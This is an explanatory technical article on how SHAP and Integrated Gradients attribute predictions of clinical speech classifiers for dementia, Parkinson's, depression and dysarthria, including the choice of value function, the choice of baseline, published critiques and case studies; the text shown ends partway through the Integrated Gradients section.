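# SHAP and Integrated Gradients for clinical speech classifiers: how the explanations work and how far they can be trusted

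## Clinical speech classifiers and what a feature attribution says

A clinical speech classifier is a program that uses a recording or transcript of someone's speech to predict whether they have a particular medical condition. Researchers have built such programs for dementia, Parkinson's disease, depression and dysarthria (slurred, weak or uneven speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles). Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi (2025) describe the clinical reasoning in *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders*. Parkinson's disease disturbs the voice, articulation and rhythm, whereas Alzheimer's disease typically causes trouble finding words and building sentences. Clinicians assess these signs by ear, which takes time, and experienced listeners often disagree about the diagnosis.

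A classifier usually outputs a single number, such as an 80% probability of dementia. Feature attribution methods divide that number among the parts of the input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) does this with a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral reference input, such as silence, moves in small steps to the real recording, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way.

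SHAP is much more common than Integrated Gradients in this field. Shankar, Goh and colleagues (2025) found SHAP in most of the 13 dementia studies they reviewed in *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline*. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a review of 30 deep-learning studies, lists SHAP for three of them, a gradient-based variant of SHAP for one more, and Integrated Gradients for none.

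Either method can only score what the model takes in, and classifiers take in speech in quite different forms.

### Three routes from a recording to a prediction

A clinical speech classifier might analyze a 70-year-old woman's one-minute description of the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of a boy reaching for a cookie jar in a kitchen while the sink overflows. The picture comes from a standard aphasia examination, and seven of the 13 studies in Shankar and colleagues' review used it. A microphone records her speech as a list of air-pressure values, typically 16,000 per second. Most teams then remove noise or even out the volume, so any later explanation refers to the cleaned signal.

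In the oldest approach, software measures acoustic features of the voice, such as pitch, jitter and shimmer, and passes them to the classifier as a list of named numbers. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Jitter is how much the length varies from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is how much the strength varies. In a voice at 100 Hz, each vibration lasts about 10 milliseconds, so three successive vibrations of 10.0, 10.2 and 9.9 milliseconds show some jitter. A voice with a lot of jitter sounds rough.

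Other features describe how sound energy is spread across low and high frequencies. A spectrogram plots this with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing energy. Each column covers a few hundredths of a second. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) compress a column into a handful of numbers. To compute them, software sums the energy in bands spaced roughly as the human ear spaces pitch, takes logarithms, and describes the resulting curve by its overall tilt, then its broad bends, then its finer ripples. MFCCs are useful to classifiers but hard to explain to a patient.

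Many clinical studies take their features from one standard list, the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS). Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research* because other sets had grown past 6,000 features, which made overfitting more likely and interpretation nearly impossible. The basic set starts with 18 quantities measured moment by moment, including pitch, jitter, shimmer and loudness. The average and relative spread of each over the recording give 36 features. Eight more statistics each for pitch and loudness bring the total to 52, four averages over unvoiced stretches bring it to 56, and six timing measures bring it to 62. The extended version adds 26 more, 16 of them from the first four MFCCs, for a total of 88.

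Pitch and loudness each occupy ten columns before any of the extensions, so in an explanation the credit for one audible property, such as a quiet voice, may go to any one of ten columns or be spread thinly over all of them.

The classifier on this route is often a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) tried both kinds in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*. They cut the recordings of 156 speakers into 4,077 segments of at most ten seconds, classified every segment, and gave each speaker the majority label. An attribution for such a system explains the label of one segment, not the vote that produces the speaker's diagnosis.

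A second approach uses only the words. In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021) describe their follow-up challenge, which supplied no transcripts. They ran Google's speech recogniser over the audio and computed 34 language measures plus an index of vocabulary variety. These are again named features. The best model reached 77.5% accuracy on the test speakers with language features and 64.8% with acoustic features.

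The alternative is to feed the transcript itself to a language model such as BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text. The explanation then assigns scores to words or fragments of words, such as "cookie", "the" or "uh". A pause gets a score only if the transcript marks it.

When a classifier uses an automatic transcript, a highlighted word may be one the speaker never said. Only three studies in Shankar and colleagues' review reported the recogniser's word error rate, which ranged from 31% to 34%. The review also includes a comparison by Heitz and colleagues, who measured how often a model ranks a random patient above a random control (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). When automatic transcripts replaced manual ones, BERT's score fell from 0.899 to 0.837, while that of a random forest using named language features fell only from 0.888 to 0.865.

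On the third route, the network receives raw audio. Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are first pretrained on unlabelled speech, where they learn to identify what belongs in masked stretches of the signal. The pretrained network converts sound into a sequence of vectors, each a list of several hundred numbers that summarises one moment in its context. Researchers then train a small classifier on those vectors or adapt the whole network to the diagnosis. Sheikh and colleagues consider these vectors the state of the art for disordered speech and call the models black boxes.

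When explaining such a model, it is hard to choose which units to score. The vector entries have no names, so a high score for entry 412 would tell a neurologist nothing. Scoring the audio samples avoids that problem, but one minute at 16,000 samples per second yields 960,000 scores, and someone must group them into windows, sounds or words before a person can read the explanation. Some networks take a spectrogram instead, and each of its cells then gets a score. The result looks like a medical scan with a heat map, but *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* points out that linking a patch of a spectrogram to something audible, like a tremor on one syllable, is harder than seeing a tumour on an X-ray.

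### The corpora, and why their size matters

Much of the evidence comes from a few collections of recordings. The Pitt corpus, which the TalkBank archive distributes, comes from a long-running study of dementia in Pittsburgh. Its participants described the Cookie Theft picture and did fluency, sentence-building and story-recall tasks. ADReSS, which Luz and colleagues prepared for their 2020 challenge, is a balanced selection of these picture descriptions, matched for age and gender. It has 108 speakers for training and 48 for testing.

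The usual source of data for depression is DAIC-WOZ. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* page describes interviews that average 16 minutes, led by an animated character, Ellie, whom a human operator controls from another room. An extended release has 275 interviews, including some in which software controls Ellie instead of an operator. Papers sometimes call this extended release DAIC-WOZ as well.

*New Spanish speech corpus database* (Orozco-Arroyave, Arias-Londoño and colleagues, 2014) introduced PC-GITA, a corpus of Colombian speakers recorded in a soundproof booth in Medellín. The patients were recorded within three hours of their morning medication. The tasks range from held vowels and rapid "pa-ta-ka" repetition to a monologue about an ordinary day. A first classifier, trained on jitter, shimmer and similar measures of irregularity, reached 91.3% accuracy on the vowel "a" but 81.3% on "e",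 although the speakers and features were the same.

TORGO holds about 23 hours of speech from only 15 people. Rudzicz, Hirst and colleagues (2012) released it mainly for work on speech recognition, in *TORGO Database of Dysarthric Articulation*.

| Corpus | Condition | Speakers | Main speech task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Dementia | 208 with dementia, 104 controls, 85 of unknown diagnosis | Picture description and three other language tasks | TalkBank |
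| ADReSS | Alzheimer's disease | 78 patients, 78 controls | Picture description | Luz and colleagues |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression and other distress | 189 interviews | Interview with a virtual character | USC ICT |
| PC-GITA | Parkinson's disease | 50 patients, 50 controls | Vowels, syllables, words, reading, monologue | Orozco-Arroyave and colleagues |
| TORGO | Dysarthria from cerebral palsy or ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) | 8 patients, 7 controls | Reading words and sentences, describing pictures | Rudzicz and colleagues |

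These numbers are small by the standards of machine learning, and they affect explanations at least as much as they affect accuracy. One of the feature sets that Luz and colleagues tried in 2020 has 6,373 features, against 108 training speakers, so many combinations of features will separate the two groups about equally well. The trained model uses one of them. Training on a slightly different sample of speakers could produce a model that uses another, with similar accuracy but a different bar chart. In TORGO, setting aside one patient for testing removes an eighth of the patient group.

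The published baselines show overfitting. In the 2021 challenge, a decision tree on acoustic features scored 78.9% in cross-validation, which tests on each training speaker in turn, but 60.6% on new speakers. SHAP would still produce a clear chart for that tree, but much of the chart could describe quirks of the training speakers.

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, assessed 66 papers that estimate the severity of depression from DAIC-WOZ. Of these, 54 report results from a single training run, so readers cannot tell how much the results would change on a second run. At least six used speech from the same person in both the training and the evaluation data, which rewards a model for recognising individual voices. When Danylenko and Unold trained their own model without that leak, it did worse than predicting the average score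 for everyone. Attributions can be computed for such a model too, but they would not show that its predictions are worthless.

Reuse of the same corpus also makes findings look better confirmed than they are. Six of the 13 studies in Shankar and colleagues' review used ADReSS. If all six ranked pauses highly, the evidence would still come largely from the same 156 people.

### Scores for one prediction, rankings for a dataset

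An attribution is a score for how much one part of an input contributed to one prediction. It is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference input. Suppose the classifier gives the seventy-year-old woman a 0.80 probability of dementia and gives the average recording, used here as the baseline, 0.50. The method divides the difference of 0.30 among the features. It might assign +0.18 to long pauses, +0.10 to a narrow vocabulary, +0.05 to slow speech and −0.03 to lively pitch. The score for pitch is negative because it moved the prediction towards "healthy". The four scores sum to 0.30, a property known as completeness.

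The +0.18 is the effect that the method ascribes to the pauses in this model, relative to a chosen baseline. It is often misread as a measurement of the pauses, which might average 1.4 seconds, or as a fixed property of the recording. Against a baseline of patients at a memory clinic, with an average prediction of 0.75, the attributions for all features would sum to only 0.05, and the attribution for the pauses might be close to zero because everyone in the comparison pauses.

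A local explanation covers a single prediction, which is the kind a clinician needs when assessing one patient. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and most bar charts in published papers are global. They are usually made by computing the attributions for every recording and averaging their absolute values for each feature.

Averaging the absolute attributions across speakers loses information. Without the signs, a long bar for pitch variation does not show whether flat or lively pitch raises the predicted risk. Averaging also hides features that matter for only a few people. If a feature moves the prediction by 0.50 for two of the 48 ADReSS test speakers and not at all for the rest, its average is about 0.02, so it ranks below a feature that moves every speaker's prediction by only 0.03. Yet it may have decided the diagnosis for those two speakers. It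 is therefore unreliable to explain one patient's prediction from a global ranking, or to judge the whole model from one patient's chart.

### Four claims that one bar chart can suggest

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained a classifier on eGeMAPS features from TORGO and computed SHAP values for it. Features related to loudness ranked highest. Readers could interpret that ranking in at least four ways, which need different evidence. SHAP and Integrated Gradients operate on one trained model and its inputs, so their scores can directly describe only what that model computes, and even those descriptions need testing.

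- The model used loudness to label these recordings.
- A model retrained on a new sample of speakers would use loudness too.
- Loudness makes clinical sense as a sign, since dysarthria often reduces the variation in a speaker's volume.
- Dysarthria caused the difference in loudness between the groups, rather than, say, the distance to the microphone.

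## How SHAP assigns credit to speech features

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. In SHAP, the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one recording and its average output.

### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. Suppose a dementia classifier takes two features, pause length and vocabulary. With neither available, the output is 0.50. The patient's long pauses alone raise it to 0.60, her narrow vocabulary alone to 0.55, and the two together to 0.80. If the pauses enter first, they add 0.10 and the vocabulary then adds 0.20. If the vocabulary enters first, it adds 0.05 and the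 pauses then add 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives the pauses 0.175 and the vocabulary 0.125, which sum to the total increase of 0.30 over the starting output of 0.50.

For d features, the same average becomes

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

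Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Efficiency, the game-theory name for completeness, requires the attributions to sum to the whole payoff. Symmetry gives equal attributions to two features that add the same amount to every set. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v. Additivity requires that when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two. The proof breaks any game into simple games that each yield a fixed payoff only when every member of some group is present. In each simple game, the dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency split the payoff equally within the group. Additivity then makes each player's share in the original game the sum of its shares in the simple ones.

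Other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Within that form, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two other properties: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set of other features as before.

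This theorem gives SHAP much of its authority. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Parkinson's Disease From an Online Speech-task*, chose SHAP partly because they considered it the only attribution method that "fulfills the mathematical definition of fairness". Fairness here means how credit is split among the input features, not how the classifier treats patients. The theorem also takes as given the value function, which is the rule for what the model outputs when features are absent. Two analysts who choose different rules can get different Shapley values for the same prediction, even if both compute them exactly.

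### What the software computes

The exact formula requires v for every possible set of features. Seven features form 128 sets, but the 88 features of eGeMAPS form about 3 × 10²⁶, so programs either sample the sets or use the model's structure.

KernelSHAP works with any model and uses a sample of feature sets. For each set, it keeps the patient's values for the features in the set, fills in the others from background data, and records the model's average output. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts those outputs from which features were present, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. With seven features, a set that contains only one feature, or lacks only one, gets ten times the weight of a set of three or four. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights returns the Shapley values exactly if it covers all the sets. When it covers only a sample,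 the result is an estimate that can vary from run to run.

TreeSHAP works only for models made of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, but it doesn't need to sample sets of features. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree and the square of the depth. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, trained a forest of 50 trees, 16 levels deep, on 100 language features from 166 speakers. No tree can have more than 166 leaves, so TreeSHAP would need roughly two million steps per speaker, whereas 100 features form about 10³⁰ sets.

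TreeSHAP has two modes. In one, when a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training recordings that went each way. In the other, it fills in absent features from background data, as KernelSHAP does. Sarpong and Commey point out that the modes give different attributions whenever features are correlated, so a paper that reports only "TreeSHAP" has not fully specified its method.

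Transcripts raise a different problem because language models split many words into fragments. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.30 only when the transcript contains both "sink" and "overflowing", and the model splits "overflowing" into "over" and "flowing". If "sink" and the two fragments are treated as three players, each gets 0.10. Adding up the fragments gives "overflowing" 0.20, twice the score of "sink", although the increase depends equally on both words. If each whole word is one player, both get 0.15.

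Partition SHAP deals with this by arranging the fragments in a tree. It joins the pieces of a word first, then words into longer stretches, and divides the credit branch by branch from the top. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players grouped in blocks. In the example, the two fragments would get 0.075 each, so their sum matches the score for "sink". With a balanced tree, the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of fragments, which makes it practical to explain a whole transcript. However, the scores depend on the tree, so grouping the same words differently can change them.

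### Two ways for a feature to be absent

The marginal value function fills in absent features with values from background data, regardless of which values the present features have. The conditional value function fills them in with values that are likely given the present features. Many papers call the marginal function "interventional" and the conditional function "observational". The two functions agree when features are independent, which is rare for speech features.

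Suppose a model computes f = 2 × pause rate and does not use how slowly the person speaks. Both features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, since people who pause more tend to speak more slowly. The patient scores 1 on both.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no features available | 0 | 0 |
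| Output with pause rate only | 2 | 2 |
| Output with slowness only | 0 | 1.6 |
| Output with both | 2 | 2 |
| **Attribution for pause rate** | **2** | **1.2** |
| **Attribution for slowness** | **0** | **0.8** |

The 1.6 comes from the correlation, because speakers who score 1 on slowness have an average pause rate of 0.8, which the model doubles. Under the conditional function, pause rate adds 2 if it enters first and 0.4 if it enters after slowness, for an average of 1.2. Slowness adds 1.6 if it enters first and nothing if it enters after pause rate, for an average of 0.8.

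Marginal SHAP shows which inputs the model's output depends on. Slowness gets zero because changing its value while leaving the pause rate alone would keep the output at 2. Conditional SHAP instead measures how much each feature reveals about what the model will output. Slowness gets 0.8 because slow speakers in this population usually pause a lot.

Either answer can mislead a reader who is asking the other question. A speech therapist who took the 0.8 as a treatment target might coach the patient to speak faster, but the model's output would not change unless her pauses changed too. A researcher who took the marginal zero to mean that speech rate is unrelated to the predictions would be wrong, because speakers as slow as this patient get an average output of 1.6.

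Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values with the conditional function, then simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that KernelSHAP therefore computes marginal values despite its conditional definition. A paper that copies the 2017 definition and runs KernelSHAP describes conditional values but reports marginal ones.

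The simplification avoids a practical problem, which is that conditional values require a separate model of how the features depend on one another. Even if we assume the features are jointly normal, the 88 eGeMAPS features have 3,916 variances and covariances to estimate, and the ADReSS training set has only 108 speakers. Errors in those estimates would affect the explanation, and a reader could not distinguish them from the classifier's behaviour.

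### Voices that no speaker has

The marginal function doesn't need that second model, but it runs the classifier on artificial inputs. In the example, about one in six background speakers scores −1 or lower on slowness, which is clearly faster than average. Marginal SHAP combines those scores with the patient's high pause rate, even though only about one in 740 real speakers with her pause rate would speak that fast.

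Some of the combinations SHAP creates are impossible, not just rare. The eGeMAPS set includes the 20th and 80th percentiles of a speaker's pitch as separate columns. If SHAP keeps a woman's 20th percentile, say 180 Hz, and takes the 80th percentile from a man in the background data, say 130 Hz, the classifier receives a 20th percentile that is higher than the 80th. Transcripts have a similar problem when SHAP blanks out words, because the model then receives incomplete sentences.

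For the model f = 2 × pause rate this does no harm, because the formula behaves the same way for all inputs. Tree ensembles and neural networks may not behave so consistently. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Almost every marginal query breaks that relation, so the explanation depends partly on how the model handles inputs that never occur in training or use. A developer can exploit this by building a model that behaves differently on such artificial inputs, so that SHAP misrepresents how it handles real ones.

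### Choosing the background data

The background data also serve as SHAP's baseline. For a weighted sum of features, marginal SHAP reduces to a short formula:

attribution = coefficient × (patient's value − background average)

If f = 2 × pause rate and a patient scores 1, the attribution to pause rate depends on the background average. It is 2 for a background that averages 0, 3 for healthy volunteers who average −0.5, and 1 for memory-clinic patients who average 0.5.

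Kumar and colleagues suggest reading the attributions together as an explanation of why the classifier gave this output rather than its average output. The average may be a strange comparison, because hardly anyone receives it. In a balanced dataset, a confident classifier scores most patients near 1 and most controls near 0, so its average is close to 0.5. A clinician is more likely to wonder why a patient scored higher than healthy people of the same age, and using those people as SHAP's background data would answer that more directly. Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline, and audio researchers often use silence.

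### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. Marginal attributions are true to the model because only features the model uses get credit, while conditional attributions are true to the data because correlated features share credit whether or not the model uses them all.

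They support the argument with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set the top features to the population average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, and it illustrates the definition of marginal attribution more than it tests it, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's marginal attribution.

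In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on only 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal SHAP also improved when they replaced the lasso with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, so the results depended on the choice of model as well as the explanation method.

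The same division applies to speech. Marginal values suit a patient who asks why a program flagged her recording, because she is asking about that program. A research team looking for speech signs of Parkinson's disease is less interested in which of several related measures one trained model happened to use, so conditional values are better in principle, provided the team has enough speakers to estimate them.

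Conditional SHAP values can also help check whether a model tracks a variable it does not receive. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional SHAP gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it correlates with the inputs. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a speech classifier that does not receive a speaker's sex still tracks it through pitch.

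The argument has not ended. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of value function as controversial.

### Objections to Shapley values themselves

Kumar and colleagues think that choosing between the two options doesn't solve the underlying problem. One of their objections concerns duplicate features. Suppose we add an exact copy of the slowness column to the pause-rate model's data, and the model ignores both columns. Conditional SHAP now divides the credit among three features. Pause rate drops from 1.2 to 0.93, while the two slowness columns get 0.53 each, or 1.07 together. Slowness, combined, now outranks the only feature the model uses, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

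Speech datasets contain many features that measure nearly the same thing. In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to XGBoost models with 82 features. At least four of these (type-token ratio, its moving-average version, Brunet's index and Honoré's statistic) measure variety of vocabulary from the same words. Marginal SHAP gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, even if it closely matches one that the model uses. But if the model uses several similar features a little, SHAP can split the credit for their shared property into several short bars, as can happen with the ten loudness features in eGeMAPS. Analysts can reduce the problem by treating each group of similar features as a single player, but they have to decide which features belong together.

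Another objection concerns the additivity axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. A patient scores 3 on pause length and 0.1 on pitch variation, so the output is 0.3. SHAP gives each feature 0.15, even though the pause length is extreme and the pitch variation is ordinary. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the scores are uninformative for such models. A reasonable defence of the even split is that neither feature produces any output without the other. Sarpong and Commey read a similar example that way, as an interaction divided equally. But a reader who sees two equal bars will probably not guess that the model multiplies the features.

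Kumar and colleagues also warn against reading attributions as advice about how to change inputs. Their example is a model with one input, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the attribution is +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so raising x further would lower it even though the attribution is positive.

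Chen and colleagues wrote partly in reply to this paper. They answer its objection to having two value functions by giving each a purpose. Their answer doesn't address the objections about duplicates, multiplication and advice, which concern how people read the scores more than whether the scores are correct.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make the stronger claim, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, that exact Shapley values can give credit to provably irrelevant features. Their example has three yes-or-no features and translates easily into speech. Suppose a classifier predicts dementia from frequent pauses when the speaker is describing a picture, and from a narrow vocabulary when the speaker is recalling a story. A man describes a picture with few pauses and a narrow vocabulary, and the classifier labels him healthy.

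The task and the few pauses guarantee that label, whatever his vocabulary. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. Vocabulary belongs to no such set, so it is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. A relevant feature can also get a Shapley value of 0. If the man had paused a lot, the classifier would have predicted dementia and the task's value would have been exactly 0, although the task and the pauses together are one of the smallest sets that guarantee that prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

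The arithmetic is correct, but whether it shows a flaw in SHAP depends on what an attribution is for. Vocabulary gets 1/8 because the Shapley value averages over every order in which features can be added, including those where vocabulary comes before the task. If every combination of features is equally likely, the model gives a dementia label to half of all speakers and to three quarters of those with a narrow vocabulary. Vocabulary therefore helps predict this man's label only until his task is known. The example does not break the dummy axiom either, since the model does use vocabulary in story recall. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Still, a clinician who sees a bar for vocabulary is likely to assume that vocabulary affected this man's result, which it did not.

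Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 predictions from small tree models with yes-or-no inputs. The software ranked all the features correctly for only 113 predictions (3.5%). Yes-or-no functions can produce many tied or nearly tied scores, which small errors would reorder, so the figure may not carry over to speech features measured on a continuous scale. It is still a reason not to read much into the order of two bars of similar length.

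One alternative to SHAP is to list every minimal set of features sufficient to determine the prediction, then rank features by how often they appear in these sets, giving more weight to smaller sets. Irrelevant features score zero because they appear in none of the sets. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, which makes the method hard to apply to as many features as the 88 in eGeMAPS.

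### Seven language measures in a German Alzheimer's study

*Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* (Wiechmann, Kerz and colleagues, 2026) shows what SHAP contributes when the model is simple. The Aachen team recorded 22 patients and 22 healthy controls, matched for age, sex and education, as they described the Cookie Theft picture. Tests of cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord, supported the patients' diagnoses, which is evidence that most dementia corpora lack. The patients were at an early stage. Fifteen had mild cognitive impairment, four had only subjective complaints, and three had mild dementia.

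The team transcribed the recordings automatically, checked the transcripts and computed 32 measures of language. A selection procedure reduced these to seven: how far a text-compression program can shrink the transcript, the proportion of content words, average clause length, average sentence length, and three measures of how common the speaker's four-word sequences are in academic, news and spoken German. A logistic regression on the seven reached 91% accuracy in cross-validation. That figure is probably optimistic because the team pooled the selections from all five training sets and then tested on the same five folds, so every test speaker's data had already influenced the choice of measures.

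Compressibility had the largest share of the total SHAP attribution, at about 31%. Content words had about 14%, clause length 13%, sentence length 12%, and the three four-word measures about 28% between them. The model's average output was −0.13, and its output for one patient was 3.88. These are log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of Alzheimer's disease and the probability of no disease, and they correspond to probabilities of about 47% and 98%. The patient's highly compressible speech added 1.79 to the average, a low proportion of content words added 1.20, short clauses added 0.48, and the other four measures together added 0.54.

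A logistic regression is a weighted sum in log-odds, so each feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the measurement's distance from the background average. This patient's chart could be calculated by hand from the seven coefficients, the seven averages and her measurements. Unlike the coefficients alone, SHAP combines the model's weights with her measurements and expresses every feature's contribution in log-odds. It cannot reveal interactions between the measures, because the model has none.

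The ranking for the whole group adds even less. When standardised features have similar distributions, the average absolute attribution is roughly proportional to the size of the coefficient, so the chart mostly shows the coefficients in order of size. Wiechmann and colleagues also report that low values of all seven measures consistently pushed predictions towards Alzheimer's disease. In a linear model, this pattern follows from having seven negative coefficients, so it is not additional evidence from the 44 speakers.

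Correlation between features also complicates the ranking. The three four-word measures describe much the same habit of speech. Each has one of the shortest bars on the chart, but together they total 28%, second only to compressibility. Measures that the selection step removed, including all those of vocabulary variety, have no bar. The vocabulary measures may have carried little information, or the seven remaining measures may have already covered it, and SHAP cannot distinguish the two. The main text does not give the coefficients, the background data or the type of SHAP explainer. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist because attributions are hard to interpret without such details.

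### Explaining a model other than the one in use

SHAP runs quickly on tree models, which can tempt researchers to explain a tree model even when a different model makes the predictions. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026) acknowledge doing this in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*. They screened for depression in 180 DAIC-WOZ interviews, using the transcript, voice and facial measurements. Their final system has a separate neural network for each source and averages the three probabilities with equal weight. They computed SHAP values instead for an XGBoost model trained on all 680 features at once.

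For XGBoost, text received 51.0% of the attribution, voice 43.5% and the face 5.5%. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti also tested the final screening system directly, by shuffling one source at a time among the participants and measuring how much less reliably it then ranked depressed people above the others. Shuffling the face lowered the ranking score by 0.023, the text by 0.021 and the voice by 0.013, so the face mattered most to the final system by a small margin, despite its small share of XGBoost's attribution.

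The two analyses use different models and also measure different things. SHAP measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not that improves the prediction, while shuffling measures how much performance drops. XGBoost's output could therefore depend heavily on the voice features without its predictions being any better for it. Shares based on absolute values also count movements that cancel out. If one voice feature raises a person's score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, both add to the voice's share, although their combined effect is zero. The final system's ranking score was only 0.558, where 0.5 is chance, so all of these differences come from models that were not much better than guessing. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti therefore treat the SHAP result as a secondary diagnostic of XGBoost and do not use it to explain the final system.

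SHAP values for the final system's three sources would have been simple to compute. The system averages three probabilities, so each source's marginal attribution is one third of the difference between its probability for the patient and its average probability over the background data. KernelSHAP could then divide each source's attribution among the features inside the corresponding network, though this would take more computation.

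Lima and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a different model. In their dementia study, a neural network on text embeddings ranked patients above controls 87.5% of the time in validation, compared with 83.5% for a random forest on 100 named language features. They chose the forest as their screening model and applied SHAP to it. This gave them a validation result four percentage points lower, but the explanations and the reported test results came from the same model.

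## How Integrated Gradients assigns credit, and why the baseline matters for speech

Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. One backward pass through a neural network computes the gradients for all its inputs, even for a long recording, so the method is practical for networks that work on raw audio. Unlike KernelSHAP, which works with any model, Integrated Gradients cannot explain a random forest or XGBoost, because their outputs change in jumps and the gradient is zero between jumps.

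### From one slope to a whole path

In a linear model, multiplying a feature's coefficient by its value shows how much the feature adds. The closest equivalent in a neural network is to multiply each input by its gradient, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this can miss an input that raised the score. Suppose a dementia score rises with pause length x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so f = min(x, 1). A patient with x = 2 gets a score of 1, all of it due to her pauses. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the pauses get no credit. A classifier's probability also flattens out near 0 and 1, so gradients can be tiny for its most confident predictions.

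Integrated Gradients collects the gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the recording x. Let α be the position on the straight line between them, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording, so that the input at each point is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the model's output F changes along the line at the rate

dF/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each term in this sum belongs to one input. Integrating that term over the whole line gives the input's attribution:

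IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Integrating the left-hand side gives F(x) − F(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so completeness follows. For the pause score with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 1, as completeness requires.

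### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues base their case on two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives some credit. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the example above, while any method with completeness satisfies it. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are built. Some other methods that pass scores backwards layer by layer violate this axiom.

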